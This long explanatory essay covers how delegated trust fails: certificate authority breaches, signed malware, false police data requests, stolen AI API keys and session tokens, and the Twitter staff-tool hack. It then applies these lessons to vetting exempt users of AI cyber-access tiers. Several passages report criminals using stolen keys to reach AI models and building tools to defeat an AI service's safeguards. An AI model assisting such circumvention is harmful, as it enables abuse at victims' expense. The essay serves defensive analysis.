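The owner of example.com generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and sends the public one to a certificate authority. The authority checks that she controls the domain, for instance by giving her a code to put on the site. It then signs a certificate that ties the name example.com to her public key. When someone visits, her server presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

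The browser checks the name, expiry date and signature on a site's certificate, then checks who vouched for the signer. An authority's most important certificate is its root. According to *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020), roots mostly sign intermediate certificates, which in turn sign further intermediates or the certificates of individual sites. The root store is the list of roots that the browser or operating system trusts. If the chain of certificates ends at a root on that list, the browser accepts the site.

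A browser generally accepts a certificate that traces back to any root in its store. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) explains that root stores typically contain hundreds of roots, each able to issue trusted certificates for any domain. An attacker can therefore choose the most careless authority. If 100 independent authorities each had a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%, and any such failure would endanger every site. A site exposed only to failures by its own authority would face a 1% risk.

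To exploit a false certificate, an attacker must also intercept the visitor's connection to the real site, which is difficult for a petty criminal but fairly easy for a government that controls the country's internet providers.

### Comodo and DigiNotar

In March 2011 an attacker broke into an account at a company that vetted customers for Comodo, a large certificate authority. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) says that he used the account to order nine certificates under seven names, including those of Google's mail service and the login pages at Yahoo and Skype. Comodo's own systems and keys were intact. An internal check caught the orders almost immediately, according to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011). Comodo revoked all nine certificates, and browsers continued to trust the company. The public learned of the attack eight days after it happened, when Microsoft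 issued a warning, which eWeek reported in *Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Skype, Mozilla Sites Hit by Fraudulent Certificates* (2011). Comodo concluded from circumstantial evidence that a state, probably Iran, was behind the attack.

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, did much worse that summer. *Black Tulip* (2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT for the Dutch government, dates the first breach to 17 June and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed one that covered Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic for weeks, until details of it appeared online on 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar found the break-in. The attack came to light because Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities Google used for its own sites, warned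 a user in Iran.

Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses affected by the interception, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to how many people were affected, since several people can share an address and one person can use many.

Unlike Comodo, DigiNotar couldn't identify every false certificate. Fox-IT found at least 531 and warned that there might be more, because the intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the same machines. Any DigiNotar certificate might therefore be false. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* records that software makers blocked them all and that the company went bankrupt. When an issuer can't say which credentials it granted, everyone who relies on it has to reject them all, including the genuine ones.

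### Why a large issuer is harder to remove

Symantec's case began in January 2017 with a public complaint about questionable certificates. Symantec first reported 127 of them. In March, Google put the number at 30,000 or more, issued over several years, in a proposal to its developers' forum. Symantec had let at least four outside organisations have certificates issued without properly supervising them. It maintained that only the 127 were mis-issued. The disagreement is partly about what counts as mis-issued, because a certificate issued without proper checks may still have gone to the right owner, though nobody can rely on that.

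Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but Symantec kept some of their trust for another 19 months after Google's proposal. In January 2015, Symantec's certificates had made up more than 30% of all valid ones. They also accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks, although busy sites inflate that figure. Google argued that sudden removal would fill the web with error messages and teach people to ignore security warnings. Users also tend to blame the browser when only one browser rejects a site. Some sites couldn't easily switch to another authority because some older devices recognised only certain long-established ones, several of which Symantec had bought.

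In the public discussion of Google's proposal, one website owner objected that it punished more than 30,000 innocent bystanders for Symantec's faults. Another participant replied that trust in an authority is all or nothing, and that site owners should blame Symantec.

Google's first plan would have cut the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates to nine months over several browser releases. Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes the months of negotiation that led to a different plan. Symantec agreed to let another authority, DigiCert, issue its certificates, and then to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set April 2018 for rejecting certificates issued before June 2016, and October 2018 for rejecting everything from Symantec's old systems.

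Many site owners still didn't replace their Symantec certificates. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular websites used certificates that Firefox was about to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. Weeks before the deadline, the share was well over 1%, even though DigiCert was offering free replacements. In *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*, Mozilla acknowledged that waiting added risk but postponed the rejection.

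Google used a gentler method to remove Entrust in 2024. From 12 November that year, Chrome rejected new Entrust certificates but kept accepting existing ones until they expired, so no site stopped working immediately. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and did not allege an attack. Chrome's policy requires authorities to provide value to users "that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion". An operator should make the same comparison before granting any exemption. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Wilkinson, Entrust's chief executive, called the decision disappointing and promised improvement. Entrust kept serving customers by partnering with SSL.com, which browsers still trusted.

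A cut-off date suits a sloppy issuer whose existing certificates are mostly correct. It would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who already had his certificates.

The market has become more concentrated since Symantec's removal. In September 2025, Let's Encrypt, a free certificate service run by a nonprofit, accounted for about 47% of unexpired certificates and DigiCert for about 22%. Browsers would find it very hard to drop either one quickly. But Let's Encrypt has popularized software that renews certificates automatically, which should make it easier for sites to move to another authority than it was in 2018.

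### A public log that nobody read

DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed for so long partly because only DigiNotar could have listed them. The remedy was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs where authorities submit the certificates they issue. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs. The logs let a domain's owner find out about a false certificate, though they don't prevent an authority from issuing one. The logs also made Entrust's gradual removal possible, because Chrome relied on the date on the log's receipt, which the authority can't backdate.

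In September 2025, it emerged that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Someone who could present one of these certificates and intercept traffic could have read users' lookups and sent the users to fake sites. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and entered the address by mistake.

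The first of the twelve certificates was issued in February 2024 and was visible in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm for more than 18 months. By then Fina had revoked nine of the certificates, five of them within about half an hour, but had kept issuing more. Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice, because it operates a log and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about certificates like these. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) acknowledges three failures. Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare had so many legitimate certificates of its own that staff couldn't keep up with the alerts. Because of that noise, it hadn't turned alerts on for every domain. When outsiders did report the problem, Cloudflare misfiled the first two reports.

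Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. It also called the discovery lucky, because most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

The damage was limited because most root stores, including those of Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android, had never trusted Fina by default. Microsoft's did. Fina had only about 200 unexpired certificates at the time, so nearly all Windows users bore the risk of trusting it without benefiting. An issuer this small is easy to remove, but its size also means that people may not watch it closely enough to notice that it should be removed.

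### Narrower powers and shorter lifetimes

A domain owner can publish a record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. Authorities have had to check these records since 2017. The records help when an impostor tries to fool an honest authority that the owner doesn't use. But the authority does the checking, not the browser, so the records don't protect against an authority that criminals have broken into or one that skips its checks, as Fina did.

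Browsers can also limit which authorities they accept for a site. Chrome's list of authorities for Google's own sites worked against DigiNotar. For some years browsers let any site set up a similar list, but a site that made a mistake could lock out its own visitors, and Chrome dropped the feature in 2019. Browsers can also restrict an authority to part of the web. After a French government authority produced certificates for Google's domains in 2013, Google limited that authority to French domains. This is a good compromise for a national issuer, because its next failure can't affect sites in other countries.

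Shorter lifetimes limit the damage from a false or stolen certificate that nobody notices. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages. It also shortened how long an authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
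|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were valid for a year. If they had been valid for only 47 days, any that Fina failed to revoke would have expired within seven weeks. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, a root also loses its authority over websites once its key is more than 15 years old. However, an attacker who holds an authority's own key can issue a new certificate whenever the last one expires.

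### Revocation lists that went unchecked

Traditionally, an authority that revokes certificates either publishes a list of them or answers browsers' queries about particular ones. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* reports that software mostly ignores both methods, because the lists are burdensome to distribute and each query lets the authority see which site someone is visiting. Browsers that did send queries usually connected anyway if they got no answer, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the query. An authority also can revoke only the certificates it knows about. For example, DigiNotar's server was receiving queries about the false Google certificate from all over Iran, but it had no record that anything was wrong.

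Browser makers now send out their own lists of the most important revocations. These worked well in October 2026, when a researcher reported that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that eMudhra had generated the keys with almost no randomness in April 2025, and that it blamed a flawed procedure. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on the day of the researcher's report, Apple two days later and Microsoft a day after that. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says that Chrome users needed no update or restart. Chrome blocked the keys themselves instead of individual certificates, so the block also covered certificates that another authority, Sectigo,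 had signed for the same keys. Removing only eMudhra's root would have left those certificates trusted.

Other software took longer to protect. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, lists more than twenty packages that needed updates, including versions of Linux and several programming languages. The public logs contained no certificates issued from the weak keys, so browsers that require logging were safe throughout. Many programs require neither logging nor revocation checks, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against them during the 18 months when this was possible.

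In June 2025, Mozilla's monitoring had already found that eMudhra had signed six revocation lists with the wrong key (*eMudhra* (2025), in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker). Mozilla closed the case once eMudhra had fixed the lists. This error and the weak keys may have had different causes, but a broader inquiry into how eMudhra handled its keys might have revealed the weak ones more than a year earlier.

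Chrome then removed one of eMudhra's two roots, and in November it announced a cut-off date for new certificates under the other. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its remaining keys were safe. By then eMudhra had decided to leave the business. eMudhra was a fairly small issuer, but some certificate holders were still affected. *eMudhra* (2026), Bugzilla's file on the weak keys, links to reports that two Indian government websites would no longer load, one of them for registering small businesses.

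Strict revocation rules also make extra work for honest certificate holders. An authority has five days to revoke a certificate that violates the authority's own published policy, even if nobody is in danger. When the Greek authority HARICA found two such violations in 2026, CESNET had to tell administrators on the Czech academic network to renew their certificates (*Information on HARICA Incidents*, 2026), and some who had just renewed because of the first violation had to do it again. CESNET advised automating renewal. Without automation, an issuer that follows the five-day rule may take a hospital's website offline over a technicality, and an issuer that wants to keep its customers will be tempted to delay revocation.

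### Company names in the address bar

Before issuing an extended-validation certificate, an authority checks that a company legally exists and that it controls the domain. Browsers used to show the company's name in green beside the web address so that customers would notice if the name was missing or wrong.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that a certificate could mislead people even when the company name on it was correct. He registered a company called Stripe, Inc. in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. Some browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the well-known payments company. The certificate authority had made no mistake, since companies registered in different states can share a name.

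Most people weren't looking at the company name in the address bar. When Google proposed to stop displaying it for Symantec's customers, SANS, a security training organisation, expected most users to ignore the change or not notice it. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019) by removing the name for some Chrome users, and most measures of behaviour stayed the same. They also surveyed people about 14 variations of how browsers show identity and addresses, and none significantly improved their understanding of whose login page they were on. In late 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar and into a panel that users have to click to open.

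Extended validation may still be useful to software, which reads every certificate it receives. But a program that relaxed its own checks for any site with extended validation would have relaxed them for Carroll's company as well as for the real Stripe.

### Signed malware

Software companies sign their programs so that a computer can check who made them and whether anyone has altered them since. Operating systems show fewer warnings for signed programs, and antivirus products are often less likely to flag them. A signature therefore works as an exemption from malware detection based on a program's source.

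*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) examined 325 signed malware samples and found that 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Attackers had stolen the keys for some of these certificates from genuine companies and had obtained others by impersonating a company. Only 27 of the 111 had been revoked by the time of the study. The other 136 samples had defective signatures, which any proper check would reject. But when the researchers added defective signatures to known ransomware, at least 34 antivirus products missed some of it, apparently because they gave credit for the presence of a signature without verifying it. These counts don't show how common the abuse is, because the researchers deliberately looked for suspicious certificates.

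The problem has continued with newer signing services. In March 2025, BleepingComputer reported that criminals were signing malware through Microsoft's service, with certificates that lasted only three days. The short lifetime was little help because a program signed while its certificate is valid normally remains trusted after the certificate expires. Otherwise, people's software would stop working. Only revocation ends the trust. In October 2025, Microsoft said it had revoked more than 200 certificates that a ransomware group had used to sign fake installers for Teams, its meeting software. EconoTimes' *Chrome and Firefox Block eMudhra Certificates After Key Flaw* (2026) reports that two of eMudhra's eight weak intermediates were for signing software. For 18 months, an outsider could therefore have produced signatures that appeared to come from eMudhra's customers.

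Allowlists inside a detector carry a similar risk. In 2019, researchers showed that Cylance's AI-based antivirus product was so strongly biased toward approving some familiar software that malware could benefit from the same bias.

Detectors should treat a signature as evidence about who made a program and still examine what the program does. A valid signature from a company with a long record can justify a higher threshold for flagging the program, but not skipping the scan.

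### Issuers of access to AI models

AI developers mostly vet their own applicants, but they already rely on outside issuers for some of the evidence. For example, established testing firms applying for Anthropic's Red Team Access can submit any one of three kinds of evidence, so the easiest to obtain sets the standard, just as the weakest certificate authority does for the web. One kind is a recent credit in the CVE catalogue. Hundreds of organisations can assign CVE numbers, and some presumably check credits less carefully than others. Anthropic can still judge each applicant itself, which browsers can't do for each website.

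Requiring two kinds of evidence from unrelated issuers would make the weakest issuer matter less. Suppose an impostor has an independent 10% chance of obtaining each of three kinds of evidence. He then has a 27% chance of getting at least one, but less than a 3% chance of getting at least two. The stricter rule would also exclude more genuine firms. If 70% of them have each kind of evidence, also independently, 97% can show at least one but only 78% can show at least two. In practice, an impostor who can fake one document is probably good at faking others, so the stricter rule would help less than these figures suggest. It makes more sense for the riskiest tiers than for all of them.

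A developer can remove an issuer more easily than a browser maker can, because it checks each user's status on its own servers and can suspend access at once without updating other people's software. But it needs a record of the evidence that supported each approval. If an accreditation body turns out to have sold its certificates, a developer without those records would, like DigiNotar, be unable to tell which approvals were sound, and would have to vet everyone again. It should also avoid relying on a single company for identity checks, because dropping that company would lock out most of its legitimate users. If the company was merely careless, the developer can stop accepting its new checks and verify existing users again as their approvals expire, as Chrome did with Entrust. If criminals have broken into the company, the developer has to act before those approvals expire.

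Certificate authorities have a simpler job than those who vet AI users, because software can test whether someone controls a domain and repeat the test every ten days, while nobody can run a similar test for a virologist's intentions. Frequent renewal can confirm that a security tester still works for the same firm, but it won't reveal why she wants an exploit.

Another difference is that no public log shows who has an exemption. If a fraudster gets access to a model in the name of a real security firm, the firm can't look up the false approval. Publishing every exempt user would fix that, but it would also tell thieves which accounts to steal. Meta raised the same objection to marking the accounts on its cross-check lists. A developer could instead let any organisation ask privately whether someone has been approved in its name. The developer could also write to the organisation, using an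 address it found independently rather than one from the application. A direct message is probably better than a log, since a small firm is even less likely than Cloudflare to read a log.

Certificate authorities also answer to several browser makers, any of which can remove them. A developer that vets its own customers both issues the credential and relies on it, and it earns money from the customers it approves. No outside body can revoke its role for careless vetting, the way an EU regulator can revoke a trusted flagger's status. Independent audits would help but would not guarantee careful vetting, since browser makers already required regular audits of the authorities they later removed.

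## Keeping credentials out of other hands

Careful vetting doesn't prevent an account takeover, because the attacker uses a credential whose holder has already passed the checks. Whatever the attacker does appears in the operator's records under the holder's name. Credentials leak mainly through the holder's own login, software keys that nobody replaces for months, the tools an operator's staff use to manage accounts, and outside vendors and resellers.

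### Police mailboxes and false emergencies

US police normally need a subpoena or a warrant to get a customer's records from a technology company. Emergency data requests are exempt. If an officer attests that someone will be hurt or killed unless the company answers quickly, the company can release the records without a court document. Often the company's main evidence that the request is genuine is the police email address it came from, so a thief who gets into an officer's mailbox can use the exemption too.

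The Justice Department charged two men who wanted victims' personal information. One had got into a foreign officer's email account and used it to send false emergency requests to social media companies. They received 27 and 25 months in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Men Who Hacked Law Enforcement Database for Doxing Sentenced to Prison*. Apple and Meta also gave out customers' addresses and phone numbers in response to false requests in 2021, according to Miller-Osborn (2026) in *Cyber Intel Brief*, a report for the monitoring company Dataminr.

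Criminals can now buy this access. Krebs on Security (2024) found a seller who charged $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request and promised a full refund if the company refused. The buyer loses almost nothing if a request fails, so the risk of failure does little to deter him. Miller-Osborn reports that in February 2026 another seller wanted $1,000 for a US police email account and $500 more for forged police identification. These offers come from criminals' advertisements, and some of the accounts may not work.

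Verizon received more than 127,000 police demands in the second half of 2023, including over 36,000 emergency requests, and provided records in about 90% of cases. Most of the demands were presumably genuine, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often false ones succeed. Companies catch some false demands. According to the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), PayPal rejected a forged request about a supposed child trafficking investigation, even though it included a case number.

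About 60 companies were using Kodex, a startup that vets officials before they can send requests. Krebs on Security reports that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests Kodex handled in a year failed a second check, and that it suspended nearly 4,000 police users. Some of those users may have been honest officers with faulty paperwork. Kodex gives a higher rating to officials with a long record of valid requests, which is reasonable but makes their accounts the most useful ones to steal. Hackers soon targeted Kodex accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* describes screenshots from a compromised account, which show a form for sending requests to Meta, LinkedIn, Discord, Snapchat and others. The seller in Miller-Osborn's report asked $2,000 for a Kodex account, twice the price of a police mailbox. An advantage of Kodex is that once it spots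 a false request to one company, it can protect the others.

The best defence is to call back. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Replying by email isn't enough, because the thief is reading the mailbox. Miller-Osborn recommends phoning the police department on its publicly listed number for every emergency request. The call takes a few minutes, and a thief who controls only the mailbox can't answer it. Calling back won't stop an officer who abuses his own position, and a small department may be hard to reach at night.

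Companies should verify smaller requests too, even ones that seem harmless. Kodex's founder, a former FBI agent, told Krebs on Security that an impostor might first ask a company to freeze an account, then use the trust this earns to have the money seized weeks later.

### Keys that work for whoever has them

Programs use API keys without anyone logging in, so no second factor protects the keys. A copied key works until it expires or someone cancels it. Developers often leave keys in public code or on websites by mistake.

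In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was producing illicit content with keys belonging to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, and that Microsoft sued ten people that December. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, resold the access with instructions for making sexual images of people, often celebrities, without their consent. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam (The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025)).

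Storm-2139 used stolen keys to get into the service, but its members still had to defeat the safeguards. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) accuses the people it named of developing tools to do this. The group would have had fewer safeguards to defeat if it had used an exempt customer's key.

Attackers used stolen keys for more serious crimes in 2026. Anthropic's September threat report describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A lone activist who targeted European political parties ran his campaign for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that his traffic blended in with the owners'. The owner of a stolen key is also billed for the thief's use.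 Anthropic did not report that any of these keys had an exemption, and the attackers used Anthropic's less capable models. But it found other groups trying to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs.

Browser logins have a similar weakness. After a login, the site gives the browser a session token, a string that keeps the user logged in. Malware on the user's computer can copy the token, and a thief who loads it into his own browser is then logged in as that user, without needing a password or a second factor. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* (2026) examined data from 5,871 infected computers that criminals had released for free in August 2026. It found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the computers, about one in 15. Of those tokens, 164 had not yet expired, though an unexpired token may still fail, for instance because the user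 has logged out. The data also contained 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services. Okta sells protection against this kind of theft, but the data suggests that stolen AI access is easy to obtain.

Short lifetimes limit the damage from stolen credentials, as they do for web certificates. If a company replaces its keys every seven days, a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. That is still long enough to do a lot of harm. Anthropic reports that one attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Replacing keys also doesn't help if the thief still has access to the machine. One group's malware monitored infected computers and sent its operators each new login as it appeared.

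It is better for software not to use a permanent key. With workload identity federation, a company's server proves its identity to a system the company already runs and receives a temporary pass, typically good for an hour or less. This leaves no permanent key for anyone to expose in public code, but an intruder who controls the server or the system that issues the passes can keep requesting them. *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes attackers who used a leaked administrator key for Amazon's cloud to subscribe to AI models at the owner's expense. A firm that uses a model through a cloud provider must therefore protect its cloud administrators' accounts as carefully as its access to the model.

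Device binding protects browser sessions. The browser keeps a secret on the user's computer and uses it to prove repeatedly that the session token is still on the same machine. A copy of the token won't work on another machine. Malware can still act from the infected computer, though this is slower and the access is harder to resell. Some versions of Chrome already support device binding, but Okta notes that each website must also add support. Until then, an organisation can restrict logins to its own network addresses, which is practical for an office but awkward for a freelance tester who travels.

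### Twitter's staff tools

In July 2020, attackers took over some of the best-known accounts on Twitter without stealing anything from their owners. They phoned Twitter employees, claimed to be from the IT department, and persuaded them to log in on a fake page. They deceived four employees, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020), which summarises the investigation by New York's financial regulator. The first victim couldn't manage users' accounts, but the attackers used that person's access to find colleagues who could.

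About 24 hours after the first calls, the attackers were using Twitter's support tools to change the login details of prominent accounts. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). A stronger password would not have helped Barack Obama or Bill Gates, because the attackers could replace it.

The attackers first took over accounts with short, desirable names, hoping to sell them, and then moved on to verified accounts. SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* reports that the regulator thought they wanted the badge to make their scam look legitimate. They promised to double any bitcoin that people sent them and stole about $118,000. ForkLog reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase alone blocked about 5,670 transfers worth around $1.3 million, 11 times what the attackers received, although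 that total may include repeat attempts by the same customers.

Twitter didn't know which accounts the attackers would take next, so it stopped verified accounts in general from posting. Engadget staff tried both kinds of account and found that users without a badge could still post (*Twitter temporarily disabled tweets from verified accounts*, 2020). NBC News opened a temporary account and shared that account's posts from its verified one. The National Weather Service office in Lincoln, Illinois, whose account had not been hacked, published no new posts from 4:49 to 7:38 p.m., while tornado warnings were in effect, according to local reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *Today’s Twitter Breach Reveals How It Is Often Used as Critical Infrastructure*.

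The freeze was probably justified, since the attackers could have posted a false tornado warning as easily as a bitcoin scam. But it silenced the users whose posts mattered most in an emergency. An operator that may need to suspend a whole tier should plan another way for emergency services to reach the public.

Twitter's employees already used two-factor login. The attackers entered each stolen password on the real site, which sent the employee a request to confirm the login, and some employees confirmed it. Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a physical security key, prevents this because the device responds only to the real site's address, so even an employee who is fooled by a fake page can't give it a usable credential. It doesn't protect the session token that the site issues after login, so an operator also needs to bind the token to the device or keep sessions short.

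Fewer employees should also have such tools, and no employee should be able to use the most powerful functions alone. Twitter cut back its staff's access after the attack, which slowed support. A platform could require a second employee to approve any change to a verified account's email address. At an AI developer, the most dangerous tool may be the one that assigns customers to access tiers, because anyone who controlled it could exempt themselves without applying. Meta's cross-check lists had the same weakness, because a single employee could add to them.

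### Contractors, evaluators and cheap resellers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to members of Project Glasswing. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using it since the first day. According to Bloomberg's account, as summarized in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group on Discord had guessed where the model was hosted, apparently with some help from someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

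Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems. It did not confirm how the group got in, who helped, or how long the access lasted.

If Bloomberg's account is right, unvetted people spent two weeks using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. They could do this because the vendor's environment let people in without checking whether they had permission to use this particular model. Hiding the model's location could not replace that check, because a location can be guessed or leaked.

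David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person would make a leak likely. If 2,000 people had access and each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was the ease of this leak.

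Companies that test AI models are attractive targets because developers may give them early or less restricted versions. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal group broke into an AI vendor's test environment and stole its keys to several providers' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. It also sent people to fake verification pages, where they completed a genuine identity check while the group captured the verified session. An operator relying on that session would not have known that someone other than the verified person was using the account.

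Cheap resellers can also steal credentials. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. An exempt user trying to save money could lose her credential this way without meaning to share it.

Anthropic already requires its customers' contractors to meet the same conditions as the customers. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply in its own name. A developer should treat its own vendors the same way, with named users, phishing-resistant login, controlled devices, and access that ends when the contract does. The model's servers should also check each user's permission, wherever the request comes from. These checks would make new contractors wait longer to start work, but without them an attacker can avoid the strict rules for exempt customers by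 going through a vendor.

### Security rules for exempt users

The table shows the security rules that Anthropic sets for each tier of its Cyber Verification Program. The Console is the website where developers manage their keys and divide their projects into workspaces. An attestation is the organisation's own statement that it meets a rule.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access | How Anthropic checks |
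|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Two or more factors; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on | Attestation |
| API keys in the Console | Must expire within seven days; no keys from 15 December 2026 | None | None | The workspace stays inactive until it complies |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | 75, including every administrator | 25, including every administrator | The Console counts them |
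| Workspace | Any except the default one | Same | Same | The Console enforces it |
| Staff and devices | No such list | Company email accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Same, plus managed devices with malware protection | Attestation |

The change on 15 December matters because Defense Access is the easiest tier to join. Until then, an organisation can meet the login rule with the kind of two-factor login that failed at Twitter. Anthropic recommends moving to workload identity federation before the deadline. The move is routine for a large company, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software may find federation hard to set up.

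Anthropic's instructions for the upper tiers are inconsistent. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they replace API keys every seven days, but also requires them to have keys turned off in the Console. The weekly rule may be meant for customers who access the models through other routes, such as a cloud provider.

Limiting the number of approved users gives an attacker fewer people to target. If each account has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 53% with 75 approved users and 22% with 25. The company in the earlier example, with three security engineers and forty salespeople, would face a 35% risk if all 43 accounts were exempt and 3% if only the engineers' were. Administrators count towards the limit even if they never test anything, which is sensible because they can give access to others. But if an organisation exceeds its limit,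 all its workspaces lose their exemption until it removes someone, so an administrator who adds a 76th person by mistake can interrupt everyone's work.

Separate workspaces limit what a single theft exposes. Suppose a firm uses one workspace for its customer-service chatbot and another for penetration testing. If only the testing workspace is exempt, a thief who copies the chatbot's key still faces the ordinary safeguards. Anthropic advises organisations with several tiers to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. Separation doesn't help if one stolen login opens all of them.

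Since 1 June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on its Advanced Account Security setting. An organisation can instead attest that its single sign-on system uses phishing-resistant login. OpenAI can presumably check an individual's setting, since the account is on its own system. When an employee logs in through her company's system, OpenAI may see only that the company approved the login. So it relies on the organisation's word, even though an organisation has many employees an attacker could deceive.

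A false attestation gives an operator grounds to remove a customer after a theft, but it doesn't prevent the theft. An operator could ask for evidence that the customer follows the rules the operator can't enforce itself, such as an outside auditor's report on the customer's devices or a record of its login settings. For the highest tiers, the operator could also, with the customer's agreement, send approved users a fake login page to see whether any of them can still log in with a password.

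## Handling reports from trusted flaggers

A platform acts faster or less carefully against posts that a trusted flagger reports, but it doesn't check the flagger's own posts any less strictly. The more the platform defers to the flagger, the more harm a false report can do.

### Priority, presumption and automatic action

Priority is the weakest privilege a platform can give a flagger. A reviewer looks at the flagger's report first but judges it as strictly as any other, so a false report achieves little if the reviewer is careful. Under a presumption of accuracy, the reviewer assumes the flagger is right unless they find a reason to disagree. Under automatic action, software removes or restricts the post when the report arrives, and a person reviews it only if the owner objects.

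Reviewing trusted flaggers' reports first barely delays other users' reports while there are few flaggers. The European Commission's draft guidelines, which the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) cites, estimate that flaggers designated under the Digital Services Act send about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive. At that rate, a platform that receives a million notices would move 1,000 of them to the front of the queue.

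But giving trusted flaggers' reports priority can lead reviewers to presume the reports are correct, even if nobody decided that they should. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), a response to the draft from two free-expression groups, warns that platforms may check flaggers' notices less thoroughly. A reviewer with a long queue has an obvious reason to defer to an organisation that the company itself calls trusted.

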